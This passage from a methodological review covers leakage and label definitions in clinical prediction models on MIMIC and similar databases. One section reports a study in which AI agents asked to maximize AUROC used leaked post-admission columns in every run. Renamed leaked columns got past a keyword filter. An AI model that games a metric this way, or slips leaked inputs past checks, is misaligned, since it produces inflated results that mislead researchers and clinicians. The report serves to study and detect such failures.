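The procedure code is the easiest input to include by mistake. It is dated Monday, so a filter that keeps everything dated before the prediction will keep it. But coders assign procedure codes at the end of the stay, according to MIMIC's *The d_icd_procedures table*. Dates without a time of day cause a second error because MIMIC-III gives them the time 00:00:00. An event on Tuesday afternoon therefore appears to have happened at the start of that day, four and a half hours before the prediction. Albu and colleagues advise moving such entries to the end of the day, and untimed diagnosis codes to the end of the admission.

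Most of the dropped inputs have a usable substitute. The model can't use the length of the stay, but it can use the number of hours the patient has already spent in the ICU. Coders may not bill for a catheter until Saturday, but the ward may have charted it on Monday, so the chart entry can replace the billing code.

The stored time has flaws of its own. Albu and colleagues note that an extracted time may be that of the last modification. A result that doctors could read at 01:15 and that a laboratory specialist confirmed at 07:00 may therefore carry the later time. For an input this error is on the safe side, because the model only loses a value it could have had. (For labels the rule is the reverse, and the time of the sample is the right one.)

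How much this changes the AUROC depends on the task. With a single prediction at hour 24, selecting laboratory results by charted time adds a few hours of results to a full day of data, so the AUROC probably changes little. Hourly warnings can be affected more. If a model is reported to warn six hours ahead but uses each blood result five hours before the laboratory released it, its actual warning time is one hour.

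Albu and colleagues recommend a test that catches many such errors. The researcher runs the data preparation on a complete admission, then again on the same admission fed in piece by piece up to each prediction time. If the results differ, the preparation has used later data. The test would catch a missing value filled in from the next measurement. If it also compares the final scores, it would show that the bidirectional network Sheikhalishahi and colleagues used for hourly warnings draws on later data. The researcher has to cut the record by stored time, because a cut by charted time would include laboratory results that nobody could yet read.

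### Diagnosis codes

MIMIC's billing codes for diagnoses have no timestamps, and the hospital generates them only at the end of the stay, according to MIMIC's *diagnoses icd*. Many researchers still use them as inputs.

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well three kinds of model could predict death using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. They used 422,534 hospital admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, and 2.0% of the admissions ended in death. On test admissions, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976 (95% confidence interval 0.973 to 0.980), gradient boosting 0.973 and a random forest 0.971.

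The most influential codes explain why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98. The other two models relied heavily on the code for a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to restart the patient's heart. The brain death code records the outcome the models are supposed to predict. A code for a scratched cornea ranked 17th in influence for gradient boosting. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that staff record such minor complaints when nothing worse is going on, so the code may mark patients who are doing well.

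The AUROC of 0.976 does not measure how much the codes inflate a score. The cohort includes every kind of hospital admission, and its many low-risk survivors make a high AUROC easier to reach than in an ICU cohort. Ramadan and colleagues also did not train a model on legitimate inputs for the same admissions. They point out that their result beats published models with many more inputs from the same database, but those studies used different cohorts and tasks.

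Ramadan and colleagues then looked at how often researchers make this mistake. In November 2024 they searched Google Scholar for prediction studies on MIMIC, sorted them by citations per year and read down the list until they had 50 for MIMIC-III and 50 for MIMIC-IV. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted something that happens during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes as inputs, although MIMIC's makers warn against this. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that studies on private hospital data do no better, but say they have no evidence for that.

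Nobody has rerun the 37 studies without the diagnosis codes. A study that used the codes only to mark diabetes or high blood pressure probably gained little from them, because the doctors would have known about both on the first day, but a study that used the complete list could have gained a lot.

Some hospital databases mark whether each diagnosis was present on admission. Keeping only the diagnoses marked as present doesn't fully prevent leakage, because a patient can arrive with a disease that nobody has found yet. For example, if a patient comes in with unexplained abdominal pain and turns out to have appendicitis, a coder will correctly mark the appendicitis as present on admission, although the record at that moment contained only the pain. Coders also add the mark after discharge, once they have assigned the codes.

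Researchers disagree about whether to treat diagnoses marked as present on admission as known at admission. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of automatic checks for clinical prediction models, does so in its Chinese hospital data. If Ramadan and colleagues are right, its supposedly clean model still uses some information from after admission. The question doesn't arise in MIMIC, which has no such mark.

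A model may use diagnosis codes from earlier admissions, such as a heart failure code from the patient's last admission, because they are already on file when the patient arrives. Ramadan and colleagues add the condition that nobody has edited the old codes since, for example during a dispute with an insurer. A list of current problems with a time for each entry would also be acceptable, but MIMIC doesn't include one.

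Restricting the model to codes from earlier admissions removes more information for some patients than for others. First-time patients have no history, and patients from the first years of a database look healthier than they were because their previous admissions took place before the data begin. A model can't distinguish a missing history from good health unless it also receives the number of earlier admissions on file, and even that number is unreliable for the first years.

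Ramadan and colleagues want every paper to include a short statement that gives the source of each class of input and says when the paper assumes it became available. The table for the invented patient is close to such a statement.

### The gap before the outcome

Counting deaths from the moment of prediction can inflate a model's AUROC even if its inputs pass every check. Van de Water and colleagues measured this effect on HiRID, the Bern database, using a task that predicts at hour 24 whether a patient will die. They removed the six-hour gap by lowering the minimum stay from 30 hours to 24, and changed nothing else. They compared both results with an earlier HiRID benchmark by Yèche and colleagues, which has a 24-hour minimum and more inputs. The GRU in the table is a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM.

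| Model | Minimum stay 30 hours | Minimum stay 24 hours | Earlier HiRID benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.840 | 0.872 | 0.890 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.845 | 0.879 | 0.888 |
| GRU | 0.848 | 0.882 | 0.900 |
| Transformer | 0.849 | 0.882 | 0.908 |

Shortening the minimum from 30 to 24 hours raised every model's score by 0.032 to 0.034. The best and worst of the four models differ by only 0.009 at the 30-hour minimum, so a logistic regression in the 24-hour cohort looks clearly better than a transformer in the 30-hour cohort.

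The 24-hour cohort uses no inputs recorded after the prediction time. The gain comes from stays lasting between 24 and 30 hours. Some of these patients die within hours of the prediction, and their blood pressure may already be collapsing at hour 23. Some are already dead when the model makes its prediction, if they died before hour 24 and their stay officially ended a little later. Albu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model predicts death as staff disconnect the ventilator because the family has decided to end treatment, when everyone in the room already expects the patient to die.

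But the same few hours also add patients who leave the ICU alive, many of whom were presumably recovering at hour 24 and easy to rank. Van de Water and colleagues attribute the whole difference to leakage, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of adding dying patients from that of adding recovering ones.

The 30-hour rule also selects patients using information from after the prediction time, as the 48-hour minimum did in the eICU study by Sheikhalishahi and colleagues. A model in clinical use would have to score everyone in the unit. The 24-hour cohort is closer to the patients a ward would see, although the 30-hour cohort better represents those whom a warning could still help. A study can report results for both with one extra run.

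The cause of the GRU's last AUROC increase, from 0.882 to 0.900, is less certain. Van de Water and colleagues think it comes from the earlier benchmark's additional inputs, above all drugs, but they didn't test this. They say that aligning the cohorts explained half of the total difference. For the GRU, it explained nearly two thirds of the difference in AUROC but only about a third of the difference in AUPRC. The GRU's AUPRC rose from 0.394 to 0.461 with the shorter minimum and was 0.603 in the earlier benchmark, so the other differences from that benchmark affected AUPRC more than the gap did.

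### Inputs that record clinicians' decisions

Drugs, test orders, consultations and comfort-care orders (with which a team stops trying to cure a patient) are awkward inputs because they record doctors' decisions. An order written before the prediction time passes the check on stored times, but whether a model should be allowed to use it is disputed.

The argument for allowing comfort-care orders as inputs is that the information exists and improves the forecast. A hospital predicting how many ICU beds will be free on Friday has no reason to leave these orders out of its model.

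Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, accept that such inputs are available at prediction time, but object to the conclusions people draw from the score. When a doctor orders a lactate test on suspicion of sepsis and the model's risk estimate then jumps, the model is using the doctor's suspicion as a signal. It may have a high AUROC and still be unable to alert doctors who don't already suspect sepsis. It may also fail in a hospital where doctors order lactate routinely.

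Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record. A second example is the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software. An early version had an AUROC of 0.62 on all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

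In a similar test, the AUROC of an updated Epic model fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 over the whole period before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.80–0.90 when the evaluators stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dependence on clinicians varies between models, so evaluators have to measure it for each one. The measurement is rough, because cutting off later predictions also changes which patients are included and how many have sepsis, and because a doctor may have been worried long before ordering anything. Yang and colleagues therefore advise against treating the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 as the contribution of clinical judgment.

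Removing orders from the inputs doesn't remove clinicians' judgment either, because a worried nurse measures blood pressure more often and most pipelines pass information about measurement frequency to the model. Van de Water and colleagues add a marker for each missing value to their data and give gradient boosting the number of measurements of each variable. The recurrent network GRU-D also takes missing-value markers as input. A study that lists only vital signs and laboratory values as inputs can therefore still give its model information about which patients clinicians were worried about.

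Albu and colleagues suggest another solution for mortality prediction, which is to define the outcome as death or contact with palliative care, whichever comes first. The comfort-care order then can't serve as a predictor because it is part of the outcome. Having a treatment decision in both the inputs and the label is a separate problem, and antibiotics for sepsis are the usual example.

Whether clinicians' orders are acceptable inputs depends on the model's intended use. A model for planning beds can use them like any other input. For an early-warning model, the relevant AUROC is calculated from predictions made before clinicians first suspected the condition. A paper that reports only the overall AUROC hasn't supported its early-warning claim, even if it handled the timestamps carefully. Yang and colleagues propose defining the first suspicion in advance, for example as the first relevant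 test order, and repeating the analysis with another definition. They have not tested this method on a model of their own.

### How much leaked inputs add

Bao and colleagues made the comparison that is missing for the diagnosis codes by training the same pipeline with leaked inputs and then without them. They used 430,731 adult admissions from MIMIC-IV, 2.0% of which ended in death, and set the prediction time at 24 hours after admission. The legitimate laboratory inputs were the earliest values from six hours before admission to 24 hours after it. The leaked inputs were the length of stay, the procedures and laboratory values from later in the stay.

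The leaked inputs added 0.07 to the AUROC and 0.38 to the AUPRC. The AUPRC depends mostly on the patients with the highest scores, and when only one patient in fifty dies, a few leaked values are enough to move the survivors out of that group. The AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one patient who died and one who survived, and most of those pairs were already ranked correctly.

Bao and colleagues conclude that ranking models by AUROC can hide leakage. That holds for a reader who only checks whether a single score is suspiciously high. In a comparison between models, though, an AUROC difference of 0.07 is enough to come first nearly every time, and the leaky model's developers would probably credit the architecture.

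Leakage can happen without anyone intending it. Bao and colleagues ran forward selection, an automatic procedure that starts with no inputs and at each step adds the one that raises the validation score most. On MIMIC-IV it chose the invalid inputs. On an artificial dataset it picked every leaked input in all ten runs, adding the first at about the third step. Maximizing the AUPRC instead made no difference.

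### AI agents that build the models

Researchers increasingly hand this kind of work to AI agents, language models that write and run code by themselves. Bao and colleagues gave agents an artificial dataset of hospital admissions and asked for a model that predicts in-hospital death. The dataset included leaked columns for length of stay, procedures and complications that arose after admission. In one version of the task, the only instruction was to maximize the AUROC. The other version added that the model predicts at admission and may use no later information.

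In September 2026, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra each chose leaked inputs in 10 of 10 runs under the first instruction and in none of 10 under the second. Claude Fable 5.1 left the leaked inputs out in all three of its runs under either instruction. It confirmed that they raised the AUROC, then excluded them because they came too late to use in the prediction. It ran in a different setup, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the other two models.

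Agents built on older models did worse. In August, the agent built on DeepSeek V3 used leaked inputs in 9 of 10 runs even though the instruction gave the prediction time, and the agent built on GPT-4o did so in 4 of 10. Bao and colleagues have no full logs of those runs, and they changed other parts of the setup between August and September, so the newer models may not explain all of the improvement.

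The agents that leaked under the bare instruction broke no rule, because nobody had told them when the prediction model would run. A sentence in the task description was enough to correct two current models. Human researchers face the same problem, since without a stated prediction time they have no basis for calling any column in a dataset invalid.

In a further test, Bao and colleagues renamed the leaked columns to sound harmless, for example calling length of stay "severity index". A filter that searched for forbidden names caught the leak in all 10 runs before the renaming and in none after it. A check that traced each input to its source column, and to when that column became available, still caught the leak in all 10. The name "comorbidity score" or "severity score" in a paper's input list therefore gives the reader little information unless the paper also lists the columns that went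 into the score.

Bao and colleagues tested the hosted agents, including GPT-6 Astra and both DeepSeek models, only on artificial data to which the team had added leaks. About 8% of the artificial patients died, compared with 2% in MIMIC-IV. On real records, the team tested only small models that run on a local computer. With ten runs, finding zero leaks is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%. Clinicians have not yet checked the rules that decide which inputs count as available, and the team released no code with the preprint.

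### Text written after the diagnosis

Clinical notes need the same check on stored time, which is easy to apply wrongly. The discharge summary includes a history of what happened before the patient arrived. A doctor wrote that history days after admission, knowing the diagnosis, so it is not a legitimate input at admission even though the events it describes happened earlier.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much such text reveals. They studied diagnosis and measured accuracy instead of AUROC. Developers test diagnostic agents on cases that they, or a language model, have rewritten from discharge summaries. When the agent orders a test that the patient never had, a simulator makes up the result, often with access to the final diagnosis. Developers worry mainly about this simulator and about texts that name the disease.

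Zhu and colleagues took 1,053 test cases from 27,489 emergency admissions in MIMIC-IV. Each case had a triage record, in which a nurse notes the patient's main complaint and vital signs on arrival at the emergency department. They asked four language models to choose the right diagnosis from 50 groups. On average, the models were right in 25.4% of cases when given the triage record and the patient's earlier medical history, 39.7% when given a summary in the style of the existing benchmarks, and 45.3% when given the history from the discharge summary. A repeat on 1,091 other patients, with the rule for success fixed beforehand, again found large differences of 11 and 18 percentage points.

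Removing the names of diagnoses from all the texts lowered every score by a few points but left the differences between the scores unchanged. The texts still contained clues that a filter for disease names doesn't catch, such as "melena", black stool that points to bleeding in the gut, and "flatus", which turns up in cases of blocked intestine. Rewriting the triage record as a story, in case the models did better on prose, raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

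The simulators mattered much less. Giving a simulator the diagnosis improved how well a classifier trained on real laboratory results could identify that diagnosis from the simulated ones by at most 1.4 points. Zhu and colleagues found signs that simulated results can help an agent that relies on them, but in a small group of 175 cases selected after the main tests.

Agents that could order examinations also did better with the hindsight texts, by 7 points with the summaries and 12.5 with the discharge histories. The ranking of the six agents barely changed, so a leaky benchmark may still rank systems roughly correctly while overstating how well they all perform. This may not hold for mortality models that use different inputs, because the leak may affect only some of them.

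The differences are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because a doctor in the emergency department talks to the patient and learns things that no triage record contains. Some of the revealing words in the discharge history may come from that conversation. The triage version isn't entirely free of hindsight either, since its medical history also comes from the discharge summary. Zhu and colleagues recommend building cases from what staff had documented on arrival, or at least reporting a score on such cases beside the main one. To separate hindsight from good history-taking, researchers would need the notes that emergency doctors write at the bedside, which MIMIC doesn't include.

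## Defining the outcome

A label may use anything in the record, including entries made after discharge, because the model never receives the label as input. The checks on stored times therefore matter less for labels. Labels are hard to compare because studies use the same word, such as "mortality" or "sepsis", for outcomes they compute differently.

### Death

Researchers studying mortality have to choose which deaths to count, usually those in the ICU, those before hospital discharge, or those within a fixed period such as 30 days or a year.

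Van de Water and colleagues used death in the ICU as their outcome because some of their databases don't record deaths elsewhere in the hospital. They still needed a different method for each database. MIMIC-IV has a single flag for death during the hospital admission, so they counted an ICU death if the patient's last ward was an ICU. For HiRID, they took the last heart rate or arterial pressure reading as the time of death. For Amsterdam, they used the time of ICU discharge, because the date of death comes from outside the ICU and may be imprecise. In the resulting cohorts, 5.5% of stays in eICU, 7.3% in MIMIC-IV and 15.8% in Amsterdam ended in death.

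Whether a patient dies in hospital depends partly on the hospital's discharge practices. If a hospital sends dying patients to a hospice, an in-hospital mortality label counts them as survivors. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) therefore records hospice discharges along with deaths in hospital. Measuring deaths within a fixed period avoids the problem but requires death records from outside the hospital.

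The choice changes both the prevalence and the difficulty of the task. Huang, Yang and Rahmani (2025), in *MIMIC-Sepsis*, built a cohort of 35,239 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 14.5% died in hospital and 25.1% within 90 days. If nobody died in hospital after day 90, then out of every 1,000 patients 145 died in hospital, 106 died later but within 90 days, and 749 survived the 90 days. Suppose a model ranks the hospital deaths above the survivors in 88% of pairs, the later deaths above the survivors in 72%, and the hospital deaths above the later deaths in 70%. These three percentages are invented. The same scores then give three AUROCs:

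| Label | Prevalence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 14.5% | 0.86 |
| Death within 90 days | 25.1% | 0.81 |
| Death within 90 days, hospital deaths excluded | 12.4% | 0.72 |

Death in hospital and death after discharge have similar prevalences here, but their AUROCs differ by 0.14. Patients who die in hospital are often visibly failing when the model scores them, whereas many later deaths follow an apparent recovery. If a paper reports "90-day mortality" without saying how it handled hospital deaths, readers can't tell which of the last two tasks the model was predicting.

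Models that repeat their prediction during the stay also need a rule for deaths that occur soon after a prediction. *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (2026) predicts in-hospital death between 6 and 30 hours after each prediction and includes every monitored patient. Read literally, this definition makes a patient who dies three hours after the prediction a negative case, so giving that patient the highest score in the unit would lower a model's AUROC. Excluding such patients, as van de Water and colleagues did by requiring a stay of at least 30 hours, avoids this penalty but selects patients using information that is unavailable at the time of prediction.

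### The Sepsis-3 rule

No laboratory test establishes that a patient has sepsis. In 2016 a task force of 19 specialists redefined it as life-threatening organ dysfunction that arises when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, concede that no clinical measurement captures that faulty response. Researchers who work with records therefore use substitutes, which Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, tested on 1.3 million hospital encounters in Pennsylvania. The rule has five steps:

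1. Look for a suspected infection, which requires both an antibiotic and a culture (a sample of blood, urine or another fluid that the laboratory checks for microbes). If the antibiotic came first, staff must have taken the sample within 24 hours. If the sample came first, a doctor must have ordered the antibiotic within 72 hours.
2. Date the suspicion at the earlier of these two events.
3. Open a window from 48 hours before the suspicion to 24 hours after it.
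4. Calculate the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) throughout the window. It gives 0 to 4 points each for the lungs, blood clotting, the liver, the circulation, the brain and the kidneys, so the total runs from 0 to 24.
5. Classify the patient as septic if the score rises by at least two points.

This procedure decides who has sepsis without fixing when it began. Seymour and colleagues dated only the infection, because they wanted to know which infected patients were likely to die. A model that warns of sepsis needs an hour of onset, and researchers have derived three from the same rule:

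$$t_{\text{sepsis}}=t_{\text{SOFA}},\qquad t_{\text{sepsis}}=t_{\text{suspicion}},\qquad t_{\text{sepsis}}=\min(t_{\text{SOFA}},\,t_{\text{suspicion}})$$

Van de Water and colleagues define sepsis onset as the time of organ failure. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* uses the time of suspected infection, and *Applying artificial neural network for early detection of sepsis* uses the earlier of the two.

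### One patient, three onset times

A hypothetical patient enters the ICU at 08:00 on Monday, after an operation, with a SOFA score of 4. By 18:00 the score has fallen to 2. At 10:00 on Tuesday a nurse takes a blood culture, and at 13:00 the patient receives an antibiotic. At 16:00 the mean blood pressure drops below 70 mmHg, which adds a point to the score. A blood sample at 20:00 shows worse kidney function, which adds another. The score never rises above 4.

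| Onset rule | Onset | An alarm at 14:00 on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | Tuesday 20:00 | six hours early |
| Suspicion of infection | Tuesday 10:00 | four hours late |
| Earlier of the two | Tuesday 10:00 | four hours late |

If the score had risen at 06:00 on Tuesday, before the culture, the rule that takes the earlier event would instead have given the same time as the organ-failure rule.

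These dates are based on the rise from the lowest score of the previous 24 hours, the method van de Water and colleagues use. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit*, a study on MIMIC-III, compares each hour's score with the score at the start of the window. For this patient, the window starts on arrival because no earlier data exist, and the starting score is 4. The score never reaches 6, so the patient would not count as septic in that study.

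Other studies depart further from the original rule. *FedSepsis* dates sepsis to the latest time window in which both criteria hold. *Rare Event Early Detection* (2026), a dataset of trauma patients, dates it to the earliest qualifying culture and searches for organ failure over seven days. It finds sepsis in 535 of 1,570 admissions, and onsets peak on day five.

Some differences come from the databases. HiRID and eICU have no microbiology data, so van de Water and colleagues inferred suspected infection from antibiotics alone. To exclude preventive treatment, they also required three days of continuous antibiotics. Their sepsis prevalence in HiRID was 6.6%, compared with as much as 37% in an earlier study by Moor and colleagues, and they suspect the three-day requirement explains the difference.

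Huang and colleagues relaxed the rule by accepting either antibiotics or a positive culture as a sign of infection. Only 66.3% of their sepsis patients received antibiotics, which the original rule required. They found 35,239 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, while van de Water and colleagues found 3,730 septic stays. Van de Water and colleagues also excluded stays in which sepsis began before the ICU or in its first six hours, so the infection rule explains only part of this nearly tenfold difference.

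The SOFA score has also changed, with a revised version, SOFA-2, appearing in October 2025. It accepts a fingertip oxygen reading where staff took no arterial blood sample, and it adjusts urine output for body weight. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied both versions to 74,615 patients with suspected infection in MIMIC-IV, eICU and the Amsterdam database. The versions agreed on whether the patient had sepsis in 89.6% of cases. Among patients who were septic under both, onset fell in the same hour for only 61%, earlier with SOFA-2 for 23% and later for 16%. Zhu and colleagues trained models to predict death rather than sepsis onset, so their study doesn't show how SOFA-2 affects the AUROC of an early-warning model.

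### What the definition does to the AUROC

One research team compared the three onset rules on MIMIC-III. It trained gradient boosting, an LSTM and a Cox model (a regression method for the time until an event) to produce an hourly score for the risk of later sepsis. It excluded patients who had received antibiotics before the ICU, planned surgical patients, and anyone whose sepsis began in the first four hours. The same data yielded between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis, depending on the definition.

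Changing the onset rule shifted a model's AUROC by 0 to 6 points (on a scale of 100), while changing the model under a fixed rule shifted it by 1 to 5. Every model had its highest AUROC when onset was defined as the time of suspicion and its lowest when it was defined as the earlier of the two events. Gradient boosting was the best of the three models under each rule, but its AUROC with the earlier event was lower than that of the worst model, Cox, with the time of suspicion. A reader comparing two papers that each reported one of these two results would have wrongly chosen the Cox model.

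The team then checked where the gap came from. Dating sepsis to the earlier of organ failure and suspected infection puts more onsets in the first four hours, so the four-hour exclusion removes more patients. It removes, for example, a patient whose organs start to fail at hour two and whose doctors first suspect infection at hour ten. If onset is dated to the suspicion instead, the patient stays in the cohort, and the model gets eight hours of visible organ failure before the onset it has to predict.

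When the team retrained the models for the other two rules on only the patients who passed the strictest exclusion, the models' scores fell and the score gaps between definitions narrowed, especially for the LSTM and the Cox model. Most of the apparent effect of onset time therefore came from cohort selection. The length of the window used to search for a SOFA rise greatly changed the number of patients but barely affected the AUROC. The test sets had only 140 to 317 admissions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

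Van de Water and colleagues made a wider comparison on MIMIC-IV, using three definitions of sepsis: their own version of Sepsis-3, a version by Moor and colleagues without the three-day antibiotic requirement, and a 2016 definition by Calvert and colleagues based on the older Sepsis-2 criteria. Those criteria rely mainly on signs of inflammation.

| Definition | Stays | Share with sepsis | Gradient boosting | GRU | Lead of the GRU |
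|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, three days of antibiotics | 67,056 | 5.6% | 0.759 | 0.792 | 0.033 |
| Sepsis-3, Moor and colleagues | 53,642 | 16.7% | 0.724 | 0.809 | 0.085 |
| Sepsis-2, Calvert and colleagues | 65,901 | 3.7% | 0.622 | 0.892 | 0.270 |

The GRU, a recurrent network, performed best under every definition, but its lead over gradient boosting varied eightfold. The definitions can't be ranked from easy to hard, because the GRU had its best score under Sepsis-2, where gradient boosting had its worst. A reader therefore can't correct for the definition by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. A developer who wanted to favour a recurrent network could choose the Sepsis-2 label and report a lead of 0.27.

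The cause of that lead is uncertain. The inputs included the classic signs of inflammation (temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white cell count). The GRU receives them as hourly series and gradient boosting only as summaries, which may have helped the GRU reconstruct the label. Van de Water and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The ranking of the models also reversed between the two experiments, which used different databases, inputs and cohorts. Gradient boosting beat the recurrent network under every onset rule on MIMIC-III but lost to it under every definition on MIMIC-IV. Results can vary even between runs in one paper. Elsewhere van de Water and colleagues report 0.836 for the GRU and 0.775 for gradient boosting on MIMIC-IV under their default definition, 0.044 and 0.016 above the figures in the table. The setup presumably differed.

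AUPRC is even harder to compare across definitions because its chance level equals the prevalence. The GRU's AUPRC rose from 0.061 to 0.177 between the two Sepsis-3 versions, but the share of stays with sepsis also tripled, which probably explains most of the rise.

### Labels built from the inputs

A label is circular when the model's inputs include the measurements that define it. Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, criticized several well-known sepsis models for this. The developers used a formula to calculate the label from measurements such as creatinine, bilirubin and platelets, then gave the model the same measurements. Such a model is trained to reproduce the formula, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the formula identifies sepsis, and the model is unlikely to discover warning signs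 that the formula omits.

Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, used data from 620 patients in a surgical ICU in Mannheim to show the effect of including the measurement that defines the outcome among a model's inputs. They used generalized additive models, which add up one curve per input, so each input's contribution is visible. The liver part of the SOFA score depends only on bilirubin. Without bilirubin, the other inputs explained 26% of the variation in the liver score. With bilirubin included, the model explained 100% and the curves of the other inputs went flat.

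Adding suspected infection as an input raised the fit for the full Sepsis-3 label from 6% to 98%. Only 522 of 28,122 observations with an infection had a SOFA score below 2, so the score added nothing, and the Sepsis-3 label in that ICU was in practice a label for suspected infection.

They also trained a neural network to predict the liver score, and it was right in 97% of cases. When they withheld bilirubin at test time, it predicted a normal liver 99.7% of the time and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, roughly what it would get by always predicting "normal". A ward where staff rarely measure bilirubin would get the same result.

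These experiments concern the patient's present state, where circularity is worst. A model that predicts sepsis six hours ahead receives the current bilirubin, while the label depends on later values. This reduces circularity but doesn't remove it, because many definitions use measurements accumulated over time. One criterion for acute kidney injury, for example, is low urine output for at least six hours, so after five such hours, one more is enough to meet it. Van de Water and colleagues included urine output among their inputs. On MIMIC-IV, their GRU reached an AUROC of 0.907 for kidney injury, compared with 0.838 for gradient boosting and 0.771 for logistic regression. Some of that lead may come from the GRU's ability to track how long output has been low.

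Removing every defining measurement from the inputs would discard signs that doctors also look at, such as falling blood pressure and rising creatinine. A less drastic option is to use only data from before the onset, as the team that compared onset rules on MIMIC-III did, and to leave a gap between the data and the onset. *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* counts sepsis only if it begins between one and six hours after the prediction, and excludes patients who already have it. Researchers can also train the model a second time without the defining measurements and report both scores.

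Hagmann and colleagues offer a test that searches for the smallest set of inputs needed to reproduce the label, then checks whether the other inputs stop contributing once that set is present. The test also works on a finished model's predictions, so an outsider can apply it without the training data.

Schamoni and colleagues labeled sepsis using doctors' judgment rather than the guidelines. Senior intensivists in Mannheim recorded every day whether each patient had sepsis. Pairs of doctors who rated the same patients agreed almost perfectly (0.94, where 1 is complete agreement), but their judgments agreed only weakly with Sepsis-3 labels computed from the same records (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A model trained on the doctors' labels reached AUROCs comparable to those of models trained on far more patients.

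The weak agreement is the more important result because it suggests that a model can predict the Sepsis-3 label well and still often contradict the doctors at the bedside. The doctors' labels also have drawbacks, since they give a day rather than an hour and come from one surgical unit. The doctors knew which patients were receiving antibiotics, so their labels are not fully independent of treatment. Nobody can collect such judgments retrospectively for patients in MIMIC.

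Yang and colleagues propose a variant that would work on old records. Reviewers would see only what was on file at a given moment, without knowing what happened to the patient later, and judge whether the patient had already departed from the expected course. This would give a time from which a deterioration was recognizable, but experts would have to spend many hours reading.

Billing codes can also label outcomes that laboratory values do not define. They are legitimate labels if developers keep them out of the inputs, as Harutyunyan and colleagues' phenotyping task requires. But they carry no date, so a model that predicts a pneumonia code from the first day's data may be recognizing a disease doctors had already diagnosed on arrival. Singer and colleagues add that researchers select sepsis codes inconsistently and that payment rules in some countries favour coding sepsis, so a model trained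 on such labels partly learns hospitals' billing practices.

### Antibiotics as an input

Every Sepsis-3 case has an antibiotic, so a model that receives antibiotic orders as input may receive part of its own label. How much of the label it receives depends on the onset rule. Under the organ-failure rule, the SOFA score may rise up to 24 hours after infection is suspected. By 14:00 on Tuesday, the invented patient has a culture and an antibiotic on record. Half of the definition is met, so the model only has to predict that the SOFA score will rise. Its six-hour warning also comes an hour after the doctors started treatment.

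The other two rules prevent this for the qualifying pair of events, because both events fall at or after the onset. *Rare Event Early Detection* dates sepsis by the culture alone, which leaves a partial leak because the antibiotic may come before the culture.

Excluding antibiotics doesn't ensure that a model predicts sepsis early enough to be useful. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, point out that fever and a racing pulse may appear when sepsis is already obvious to the staff but the formal criteria are not yet met. A model that raises the alarm at that point can have a good AUROC but is of little use to them.

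These effects are hard to separate afterwards, as with the early version of Epic's sepsis model. Yang and colleagues report that the developer gave its AUROC as 0.76 to 0.83, while an outside evaluation on 38,455 hospitalizations found 0.63. Lasko and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the evaluators' more careful definition of sepsis. In a separate comparison, AUROC fell to 0.47 for predictions made before treatment planning, which also suggests that the model relied on clinicians' actions, but neither comparison isolates antibiotics from other orders.

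Huang and colleagues measured the effect of treatment inputs directly, though for other outcomes. They trained models with and without data on drugs, fluids and ventilation:

| Outcome | Model | Without treatments | With treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for vasopressors within 24 hours | Linear model | 0.823 | 0.924 |
| Need for vasopressors within 24 hours | Transformer | 0.810 | 0.927 |
| Septic shock within 24 hours | Transformer | 0.919 | 0.925 |
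| Death in hospital | Transformer | 0.864 | 0.863 |

Treatment data mattered greatly when the outcome was itself a treatment. The task of predicting vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), as Huang and colleagues describe it, doesn't exclude patients already receiving them. The models may therefore have learned partly that a running infusion tends to continue. The treatment inputs also reversed the ranking of the two models, although the final difference of 0.003 is negligible. *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* avoids the problem by predicting only the first new vasopressor among patients receiving none at the prediction time.

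### Time windows for patients without the outcome

For patients who develop sepsis, researchers can train the model on data that ends, for example, six hours before onset. Patients who never develop sepsis have no onset, so researchers have to choose a reference time for them, and a poor choice can leak the label.

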